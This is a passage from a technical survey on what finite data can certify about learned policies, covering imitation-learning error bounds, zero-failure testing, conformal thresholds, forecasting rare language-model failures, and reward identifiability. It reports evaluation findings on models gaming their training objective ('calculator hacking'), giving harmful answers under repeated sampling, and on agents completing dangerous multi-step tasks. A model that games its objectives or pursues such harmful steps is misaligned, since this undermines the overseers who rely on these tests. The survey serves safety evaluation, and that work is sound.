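When the expert is deterministic, the rounded policy is constant over small patches of states, so a tiny deviation usually doesn't change the action. Cao and Xie show that the T² term disappears if the expert reacts mildly enough to deviations. Roughly, when action errors of a given size cause a deviation, the expert's correction must be smaller than those errors. Both experts in the two-system example react far too strongly to meet this condition.

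The choice of bins also matters. Evenly spaced bins map almost equal actions to the same or neighboring representative actions. Some developers instead train a neural network to choose the representatives, which can map almost equal actions to very different ones even when the average rounding error on the demonstrations is tiny. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth expert in which a learner using such a scheme loses a fixed share of the reward at every step, even with unlimited data.

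They also propose a method that reduces the rounding term to order T·q. The learner simulates the entire run in a learned model of the system, then carries out the simulated actions without observing the real system, as if the whole task were one chunk. The method requires a stable system and a model class that contains the true dynamics.

### When the learner cannot copy the expert

All of these guarantees, except the chunking theorem's comparison with its own training error, require the learner to come close to the expert's policy. A small network trained to imitate a large one may be unable to do this. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show that querying the expert becomes valuable in such cases. If the learner can represent the expert's policy, the result of Foster and colleagues implies that interaction offers little advantage.

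Suppose a task has 1,000 states with two equally good actions in each. The expert's policy then contains 1,000 arbitrary choices. Its value function, the expected total reward from taking an action and then following the expert, can still be very simple because both actions have the same value. Viano and colleagues give an algorithm, OVI, that queries the expert for actions in states the learner reaches. The number of queries grows with a power of T and the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, regardless of how complicated the expert's policy is.

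Without interaction, simple value functions do not guarantee that a few demonstrations will be enough. Viano and colleagues construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions in which the number of demonstrations must still grow in proportion to the number of states. A learner that matches the expert's reward by taking different actions may reach states that the demonstrations don't cover.

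In four simulated control tasks, learners with 2 to 64 neurons per layer were trained to imitate experts with 64. Behavior cloning and DAgger did well when the learner also had 64 neurons per layer but got worse as it shrank, while OVI did well even with 2. Both the theory and the algorithm apply only when there are finitely many actions.

Sometimes physical limits prevent the learner from copying the expert. A car may be unable to recognize a hand gesture that a human driver responds to, and a robot without a sense of touch may bring a peg to a hole but fail to insert it. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call such imitation misspecified, meaning that the model class excludes the true expert. Some error then remains however much data the learner collects.

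Interaction can reveal which unavoidable errors are harmful, but it may take a very large number of queries. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a lower bound by Jia and coworkers for a learner choosing among C policies, none of them the expert's. In the worst case, finding a nearly optimal policy takes on the order of C queries to the expert or a simulator, and C can be as large as 2ᵀ for a task of T steps, or about a billion when T is 30.

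They avoid this by requiring that, for every reward function under consideration, some policy available to the learner improves on its current one at the states the expert visits almost as much as the best conceivable actions would. Their algorithm infers a reward function and improves the policy in simulations that start at those states. The error from misspecification then grows in proportion to T instead of T². If the learner cannot reach some expert states, they recommend adding starting states from a weaker demonstrator whose behavior the learner can reproduce.

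### A certificate in two layers

Even a learner that copies the expert perfectly can fail if the real system differs from the model used in training. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, use the triangle inequality to bound the combined error. The average distance between the real system and the expert's path is at most the distance caused by imperfect copying plus the distance caused by the wrong model and random disturbances.

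The upper layer handles the copying error by training a policy to match both the expert's actions and their slopes along the expert's path, since a policy with the right slopes reacts correctly to small deviations. With N demonstrations and failure probability δ, this layer's part of the bound scales like ln(N)/N in N and like 1/δ in δ. The lower layer compares the measured state with the model's prediction and adjusts the action to cancel the difference. It needs no training, and its part of the bound does not depend on N, so more demonstrations cannot bring the total below that level.

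In a simulation with four state components and 20 training runs, the copied policy stayed close to the expert on the model. It became unstable on a system with added model errors and random disturbances, but the lower layer kept it within bounds.

The certificate requires the engineer to know a limit on the model error, the rate at which deviations shrink under the expert, and how fast the policies and their slopes can change. Training also uses the slopes of the expert's policy, which an ordinary record of states and actions does not contain. The final bound compares the real system with expert runs from the starting states in the training set, so it doesn't establish how closely the system would follow the expert from a new starting state.

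## What can a finite sample guarantee about rare failures?

Most certificates for nonlinear systems require constants that an engineer may not know, such as Lipschitz constants or the rate at which deviations shrink under the expert. An engineer who doesn't know them can still run the policy many times and count failures, which supports a statement of the form "the failure rate is below p with confidence 1 − δ".

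This is weaker than a guarantee for every system that could have produced the data. Suppose a policy completes 1,000 random trials without a failure. A policy that fails half the time would produce the same record with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so it still belongs to the consistent set. The tester rules out such policies on statistical grounds, because they would almost never produce a clean record, and accepts a probability δ of being wrong.

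### The zero-failure bound

As in the proof for behavior cloning, a policy that fails each trial independently with probability p passes all N trials with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below δ whenever p is above ln(1/δ)/N. If a tester concludes that p is at most ln(1/δ)/N whenever the policy passes all N trials, the tester is therefore wrong with probability at most δ, whatever the true value of p. For 95 percent confidence, ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so the bound is about 3/N.

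After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, or 3,000 expected failures in a million uses. Lowering this bound to one expected failure in a million uses takes three million failure-free trials. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 percent for the same bound takes only 2.3 times as many trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result, meaning no harmful responses, gives 95 percent confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below about 0.57 percent. That may be useful for common harms, but it can't show that a developer has halved a rate of 0.1 percent, because a clean result would occur 59 percent of the time at the old rate and 77 percent of the time at the new one.

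The bound applies only to the kind of situation the testers sampled. To measure how much this matters at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and estimated the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, they measured the same rates in real traffic. Most estimates were within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

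The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A larger sample from the same simulation would have made the estimate of the simulated rate more precise, but it would not have corrected for those differences.

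### Long runs and repeated attempts

A small failure rate per step adds up over a long task. To keep the chance of failure over 1,000 steps to about 1 percent, the rate per step must be about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about 300,000 independent steps without a failure.

Steps in a closed loop aren't independent, but the tester can treat each run as one trial instead. About 300 runs without a failure then show that at most 1 percent of runs fail. At 1,000 steps per run, the test again takes 300,000 steps, but only the runs have to be independent.

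Repeated attempts raise a similar problem in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a clean record means an AI agent never completed a harmful step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with four steps that the agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent at each step ten times, and it fails every time. They want to show with 97.5 percent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task.

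If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, so this record is sufficient for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it can retry each step until it succeeds, so the record is sufficient for only up to 10 attempts.

Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this. Suppose that in one deployment in ten, some advantage makes every attempt succeed, and that in the others every attempt fails. Tests from fresh starts would find a 10 percent success rate at each step. If attempts were independent, the agent would complete a two-step task in two attempts 1 percent of the time, but here it does so 10 percent of the time.

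### Designing against sampled cases

The zero-failure bound assumes that the policy was fixed before the test. If an engineer uses the same cases to design the policy, it passes them partly because it was designed to fit them. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced and Campi and Garatti later refined, accounts for this.

Suppose an engineer choosing a car's following distance samples N combinations of road surface, load and brake wear, and picks the shortest distance that avoids a collision in all of them. Removing any case except the worst would not change her choice. Cases whose removal would improve the solution are called support constraints. In a convex problem, where among other things any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, there are at most as many support constraints as decision variables.

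Let d be the number of decision variables and V the probability that a new case violates the constraint under the chosen design. If the N cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the new case, then

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. With d = 1, the right side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, just as in the zero-failure bound. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016) notes that the formula holds with equality for problems that always have exactly d support constraints, so it can't be improved in general.

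For example, suppose a controller has ten adjustable numbers (d = 10), the violation probability must be at most 1 percent (ε = 0.01), and the allowed chance that the guarantee is wrong is one in a million (β = 10⁻⁶). A simple sufficient rule, N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + d), gives a sample size N of 4,764 cases. Evaluating the sum directly reduces this to about 3,260. Testing a controller that was fixed in advance would take 1,375 cases without a violation, so using the sample to choose ten numbers more than doubles the requirement.

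*Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) uses the scenario approach to design linear controllers. It notes that without convexity, engineers don't know the number of support constraints in advance and have to assess the guarantee after solving the problem. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) notes that convexity is needed only to limit this number, so any other proven limit would also work.

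Training a neural network is not a convex problem. Even if it were, a network with a million weights would need on the order of 100 million cases to bound the violation probability at 1 percent. Engineers can avoid this by training the network on one data set and using fresh cases only to choose a single number, such as a safety margin or an alarm threshold, which makes d equal to 1 regardless of the network's size.

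### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose such a threshold. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) shows that the guarantees of split conformal prediction and those of the scenario approach can be derived from each other.

Engineers first train a model, then score each of N fresh calibration cases, giving higher scores to cases that are more unusual or that the model predicts less accurately. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (N + 1)·(1 − α) rounded up. A new case's score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α.

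The proof requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N + 1, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k/(N + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The proof works for any such distribution and any model, however bad, although a bad model leads to a large threshold.

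*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses this method to set an alarm for learned surgical policies. With 19 successful calibration runs per task and α = 0.05, k is 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. Eighteen runs would have been too few, because k would still have been 19 and there would have been no 19th score to use as the threshold.

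Under this guarantee, at most 5 percent of new successful runs should trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm catches, because the calibration set contains no failures. The researchers had to measure that separately, using 320 failed runs.

The 5 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 19 independent runs, the actual false-alarm rate has about a 14 percent chance of being above 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, they would need 59 runs if they kept the highest score as the threshold.

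### When the policy changes its own inputs

A conformal threshold can also serve as a safety margin. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and must stay at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian. The score of a recorded encounter is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions. If the threshold is r and the car stays at least 0.8 + r metres from the predicted path, it stays at least 0.8 metres from the pedestrian with probability at least 1 − α.

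This holds if the pedestrian ignores the car. A pedestrian who reacts to the car moves differently under a new driving policy, so the calibration encounters and the next encounter come from different distributions and are no longer exchangeable. Compounding error causes the same problem when the calibration cases come from the expert's runs. As *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes, a threshold is directly valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

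Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose a correction. They start with a margin known to be safe, run the policy, and compute a threshold q from the results. Before changing the policy, they set the new margin to at least

r = q + β·Δ

where Δ is the largest change in any planned action and β limits how far such a change can shift the pedestrian's path. Large policy changes therefore need large margins. The constant β comes from Lipschitz constants, so the method again needs an assumption about unobserved behavior, as covering nets do.

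They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90 percent. With the correction, the pedestrian stayed within r of the prediction in about 90 percent or more of the runs, while the margin shrank to about 0.78. When they recomputed the threshold each round but left out β·Δ, this share fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the margin had settled. The share also fell to near zero with an ordinary conformal threshold that was never updated.

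In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The correction again kept the share above 90 percent while the margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. But none of the methods, including those without the correction, led to collisions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had been trained to avoid collisions and so reacted little to the policy changes. This test is therefore weaker evidence about the value of the correction than the first.

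An alternative for language models and other policies that assign a known probability to each action is to reweight the old data. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) caps a new, untested policy's probability for each action at β times a safe policy's, where β is now adjustable. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. If the safe policy picks an action 1 percent of the time, the new one picks it 30 percent of the time, and β is 5, the cap lowers the 30 percent to 5 percent before rescaling.

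The method chooses β by first reweighting the safe policy's record according to how much more or less often the limited policy would take each action. It then raises β as long as the estimated violation rate, plus an allowance for the unknown next case, stays within the target. In tests on three data sets, the method kept violations at the target of 20 percent. In another test, a language model proposed sequences of symbols, and more than 80 percent of them were invalid without this control.

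The method corrects for changes in the policy's actions, but assumes that the situations the policy faces keep the same distribution. This assumption is more plausible for a model answering separate questions than for a car whose steering determines what it meets next. The guarantee also holds only on average, requires the chosen β to depend little on any single calibration case, and applies to exact weights that take too much computation to use in practice. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with a high-probability one, but only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

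### Forecasting failures nobody has observed

Testing one answer per request can miss failures that repeated sampling reveals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The model's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests, but when they randomly sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74 percent of the requests led to at least one harmful answer.

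To measure such small probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues sample from a modified model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight each answer by its probability under the original model. A harmful answer that is 100 times as common in the modified model counts for one hundredth as much. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. This is consistent with the zero-failure bound because these samples contain failures. But harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones.

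In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into steps. If 10 percent of prompts produce a long answer, 10 percent of those a very long one, and 10 percent of those an extreme one, an extreme answer has a probability of 0.1 percent. By concentrating their tests on increasingly extreme cases, they needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that the results don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

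Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested queries to a much larger number of untested ones. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities, assuming that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

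For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 0.0045 percent and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 0.67 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 10 and 5. If they keep halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a failure probability of about 8 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 29 percent.

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. On average, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler curve. Some very large errors raised the average, since 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Thirty-four percent of the forecasts were too low.

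They also forecast the chance that a specific harmful output would appear at least once in up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. Forecasts were better for multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, where forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average.

These forecasts can help a developer decide what to investigate before release, but they are not certificates. They have no error bounds, depend on only ten data points, and assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails if an adversary chooses the future queries after testing. Even without an adversary, the curve may not continue as assumed.

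Suppose two models behave identically, except that the second always gives a harmful answer to one query in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of including none of the queries that trigger harmful answers, in which case both models get the same forecast. But over 100,000 uses, the second model has a 63 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer. If the test finds no failures, the zero-failure bound of 0.3 percent is correct for the second model too, because it assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, but it would allow up to 300 harmful answers over those 100,000 uses.

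## What can demonstrations and preferences establish about what the overseer wants?

In the certificates described so far, the learner was either given a goal, such as stability, or aimed to match the expert. An overseer's real goal is usually not written down, so the learner has to infer it from what people do or which outputs they prefer. The candidates in the consistent set are then reward functions.

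A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy's value under R is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. The problem goes back to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can observe a controller and recover the objective function it minimizes.

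### Many rewards for one behavior

Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so a constant reward explains any demonstrations. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also notes that demonstrations from experts who always take the best action show which action is best but not by how much.

An expert who sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, if those actions become rarer the worse they are. A common model assumes that the expert maximizes value plus λ times the entropy, or randomness, of its choices. For this model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Choose any function v that gives a number to each state. Then

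R(s, a) = λ·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

explains the expert's policy exactly, and every reward that explains it has this form. With n states and k actions, R consists of n·k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n·(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers, the values of v, stay free however many demonstrations the learner sees.

For example, suppose a person moves between rooms A and B, and at each step either stays or uses the door, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The table gives two rewards that explain the same choices, one with v = 0 in both rooms and one with v = 10 in room B.

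| Room and action | Share of choices | Reward if v(B) = 0 | Reward if v(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 20% | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, use door | 80% | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| B, stay | 80% | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| B, use door | 20% | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Setting v(B) = 10 lowers the reward for going to B by 9 and raises the reward for coming back one step later by 10. Discounting reduces that 10 to 9, so the two changes cancel.

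Suppose someone locks the door, so that both actions in A leave the person in A. The person still tries the door 80 percent of the time if v(B) = 0, but only about once in 2,000 steps if v(B) = 10. We can't determine which will happen from the original demonstrations. Watching the person at the locked door would determine the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to such a constant. Demonstrations under two different discount factors can also do this, unless the actions have no effect on the next state, in which case the person makes the same choices under both.

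The learner can also settle the question by using a smaller model class. If it knows that the reward depends only on the room, the original demonstrations imply that a step in B is worth 1.54 more than a step in A.

### Which ambiguities are harmless?

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the learner does with the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a condition on two functions. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce in unlimited quantity, and let g(R) be what the learner wants to compute, such as an optimal policy. The data are sufficient if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. If two rewards share f but differ in g, more data from the same source cannot resolve the ambiguity, because f already represents unlimited data.

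Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it does change how strict a tolerance set in units of reward is. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) therefore measures a policy's loss as a fraction of the gap between the best policy and a random one.

Potential shaping is harmless too. It adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Ng and coworkers proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

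The extra terms in the two-room example changed the behavior at the locked door, even though they look like potential shaping with Φ = −v. This happened because the table subtracts the extra 9 for trying the door, even if the attempt fails. If it subtracted the 9 only on arrival in B, a failed attempt would carry no extra penalty, and the person would try the door 80 percent of the time under both rewards.

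The harmful ambiguity is therefore about which outcome of an action earned the reward. Skalse and colleagues call it S′-redistribution. It can shift reward among an action's possible next states, as long as the average stays the same, and can assign any reward to impossible transitions. Neither change affects behavior while the dynamics stay the same. But suppose a care robot learns from demonstrations in a home where nobody can open the medicine cabinet. Those demonstrations put no limit on the reward for opening it, which becomes a problem once the robot gets a key.

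### One policy for every remaining reward

The informativity test is less demanding than the condition of Skalse and colleagues because it allows the rewards consistent with the data to have different optimal policies. A policy's loss under a reward R is the best achievable value under R minus the policy's value under R. The data are informative for a tolerance ε if a single policy has loss at most ε under every consistent reward.

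By this test, the constant reward is not an obstacle because every policy has zero loss under it. If the expert is known to be optimal and the demonstrations include its action in every state, copying the expert has zero loss under every consistent reward. The learner then doesn't need to identify the true reward, as long as the environment stays the same.

Demonstrations that leave out some states may still be enough to certify a cautious policy. Suppose crossing a white cell costs 1 and crossing a red cell costs an unknown amount r. An expert crosses three white cells to avoid one red cell, so r is at least 3. From a new starting point, the robot has to choose between one red cell and five white ones. The best choice depends on whether r is above 5, which the demonstration doesn't reveal. But the white route costs at most 2 more than the red route, while there is no limit to how much more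 the red route could cost than the white one. The demonstration is therefore enough to certify that the white route is within 2 of optimal, but not that it is optimal.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar case in a simulated grid. After one demonstration that avoided red cells, the most probable reward made red cells only slightly worse than white ones, and the optimal policy for that reward crossed red cells. A policy chosen to limit the loss under less favorable rewards avoided red cells.

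### Bounding the loss under an unknown reward

To bound this loss, Brown and Niekum assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as terrain types, with unknown weights whose absolute values sum to 1. A policy's value then depends only on its feature counts, the discounted number of steps it spends with each feature. If the expert is optimal, a policy's loss is at most the largest difference between its count and the expert's for any one feature.

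This bound holds for all possible weights, so it passes the informativity test. But it requires accurate feature counts for the expert, which can take many demonstrations, and it doesn't use what the expert's actions reveal about the weights. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one 100-step demonstration that avoided collisions while changing lanes at random. They compared a safe policy that preferred the right lane with one that tried to hit other cars. The feature-count bound was 5.51 for the safe policy and 4.11 for the dangerous one, because the dangerous policy's lane use was closer to the demonstration's.

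Their alternative is Bayesian. They treat all weights as equally likely at first and assume that the expert takes better actions more often, to a degree set by a parameter c. They then sample rewards in proportion to how well each explains the demonstrations, compute the policy's loss under each sample, and report a high percentile of these losses with an allowance for sampling error. In the driving test, the bounds were 0.85 for the safe policy and 2.44 for the dangerous one.

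On 200 random grids, the bound on the 95th percentile of the loss averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was at least as high as the true loss in 98 percent of cases. An older bound, which makes no assumption about which rewards are probable, was 143 after one demonstration and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. After nine demonstrations it was still 48, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 10 with the discount factor and features used here.

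Most of this improvement comes from stronger assumptions. The Bayesian bound depends on the initial beliefs and on c. When the expert took random actions 20 percent of the time and the learner assumed a nearly perfect expert (c = 50), the bound was often below the true loss. Values of c above 1 and up to 10 worked well, but a learner with few demonstrations may not be able to tell which value is right.

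The closest Bayesian counterpart to informative data is "demonstration sufficiency", which Brown and Niekum (2017) define in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*. Demonstrations are sufficient when the bound on the loss falls below a chosen tolerance. In one of their grids, the Bayesian bound fell below 0.0074 after two demonstrations. The feature-count bound needed a third demonstration from the remaining starting point, even though that demonstration added no information about the reward.

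### How fast can a learner recover the reward?

Newer results give the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d features, with the same entropy term as in the two-room example. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the learner's probability distribution over runs differs from the expert's. Once n is large enough, the part of this divergence that better data could remove shrinks like 1/n. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning gave a rate of 1/√n. At the new rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100 times.

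The squared error in the weights also shrinks like 1/n if different weights always lead to different behavior. If some changes to the weights don't affect behavior, the learner can recover the weights only up to those changes. When the dynamics are deterministic and the model class contains the expert's reward, no method can do better than order d/n. The demonstrations don't need to cover all states.

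Behavior cloning achieves the same rate if the expert's policy has a simple description with d features. Inverse reinforcement learning is better when the reward is simple but the policy is not. For rewards that a short list of features can't describe, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for a method that first estimates the expert's policy and then solves for a reward.

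### Questions with many correct answers

A reward can be much simpler than an expert's behavior when many answers are equally good. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and describing which solutions are correct is easier than describing which one a particular student will write. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting as a model of supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on questions with example answers.

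The learner sees m training questions, each with one of its correct answers, and has to give any correct answer to new questions from the same distribution. Results like those of Foster and coworkers assume a small class of experts. Joshi and colleagues instead assume a small class 𝓡 of rewards, each specifying the correct answers to every question, and let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way.

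This is a much weaker assumption. If there are ten questions with ten correct answers each, a single reward is compatible with more than 10³⁰ experts, even if we count only experts who choose at random from some subset of the correct answers to each question.

Maximum likelihood (minimizing log-loss) can fail here even with two answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate rewards. Under the true reward, only 0 is correct, and under the other, both answers are. Every demonstration shows 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A policy that answers 0 on every training question and 1 everywhere else is therefore a maximum-likelihood solution. If nearly all test questions are new, this policy is almost always wrong on the test.

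Restricting the learner to policies that choose uniformly among the answers a reward counts as correct can also fail. Suppose one question has 200 possible answers. The true reward accepts 101 of them, a rival reward accepts 100, and they have only one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives the common answer, that answer has probability 1/100 under the rival's policy and 1/101 under the true reward's policy. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses the rival's policy, which is correct 1 percent of the time, and more demonstrations do not help.

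In both examples, the data are informative although they don't identify the reward, because one answer is correct under both candidates. A learner can find such answers by a vote among the rewards still consistent with the data. But when no answer is correct under all of them, a learner that uses a simple majority vote can make up to |𝓡| − 1 mistakes, where |𝓡| is the number of candidates. Suppose that on each question, the demonstrated answer is correct under all but one of the remaining candidates, and another answer is correct under all but the true reward. The two answers tie, and if the learner picks the wrong one each time, each demonstration eliminates only one candidate.

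Joshi and colleagues avoid this by giving each candidate a weight, which starts at 1. The learner gives the answer with the largest total weight behind it, then sees the demonstrated answer and updates the weights:

- A candidate that rejects the demonstrated answer gets weight 0.
- A candidate that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's answer has its weight doubled.
- All other weights stay the same.

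In the tied example, the true reward has weight 2 after one mistake, which breaks the tie on every later question.

The total weight never exceeds |𝓡|, because the learner's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so doubling adds no more weight than is removed. Each mistake doubles the true reward's weight, so after M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ, and M is at most log₂|𝓡|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions, even though nobody tells it whether its answers were right.

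To turn this into a guarantee for new questions, the learner runs through the training data once, keeps the policy from every step, and answers each new question with one of these policies at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16·log|𝓡| + 12·log(2/δ))/m

With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 2.7 percent. It doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or correct. It holds at the same time for every reward in 𝓡 under which all the demonstrations are correct, so it is an informativity guarantee, up to the error rate and δ. If the demonstrator's answers fall short of the best by Δ on average, the gap to the demonstrator has an additional term of order √(Δ·log|𝓡|/m).

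The learner never finds out how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers, and doing so may be impossible. Suppose there are infinitely many questions and every answer to them is correct. A learner then succeeds without any data, but no number of demonstrations reveals which answers a given expert would choose for questions the learner hasn't seen.

Syed and Schapire had used a similar weighting of rewards in 2007 for tasks with many steps and known dynamics, and their method had an error of order 1/√m. Both methods require the true reward to be among the candidates. The learner must also find the answer with the most weight, which may take far too much computation when 𝓡 contains every parameter setting of a large neural network.

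### Answers that nobody compared

People's preferences between answers also carry information about the reward. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer y has a reward r(y) and that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁))/(exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)))

A reward difference of 1 between two answers corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the higher-reward answer is preferred. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a question fits the data equally well. This is harmless when the learner only has to choose among answers to the same question.

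An answer that nobody compared is a bigger problem. Suppose there are three possible answers, but people compare only y₁ and y₂ and prefer y₁ 73 percent of the time. Then r(y₁) − r(y₂) = 1, but r(y₃) can be anything. More comparisons of y₁ and y₂ make the estimate of their difference more precise without narrowing the range for r(y₃). As in the ranking example at the start, these data are enough to avoid the worst answer, by choosing y₁, but not to find the best one, which could be y₃.

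A bound on the rewards supports a weaker guarantee. If all rewards lie between 0 and 2, then r(y₁) is at least 1, so choosing y₁ loses at most 1. Known features can make it possible to identify the best answer. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the features of y₂ are the average of those of y₁ and y₃. If the reward is linear in these features, r(y₃) must be as far below r(y₂) as r(y₁) is above it, so y₁ is the best answer. If people had instead preferred y₂ to y₁, the best answer would have been y₃, which nobody had seen.

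Disagreement among people creates another ambiguity. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A-B-C and the other half ranks them C-B-A. In a second population, half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. Both populations split evenly on every pair of answers, but nobody in the first ranks B last, whereas half of the second does. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can tell the populations apart. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a general result that identifying the different types of annotators requires rankings of three or more answers.

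### Coverage in preference training

Developers train language models on preferences in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, then train the language model to generate new answers that the reward model scores highly. They also penalize KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before preference training, with weight β. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model on the recorded comparisons alone, without a separate reward model or new answers, treating β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of answer y, where π is the policy being trained.

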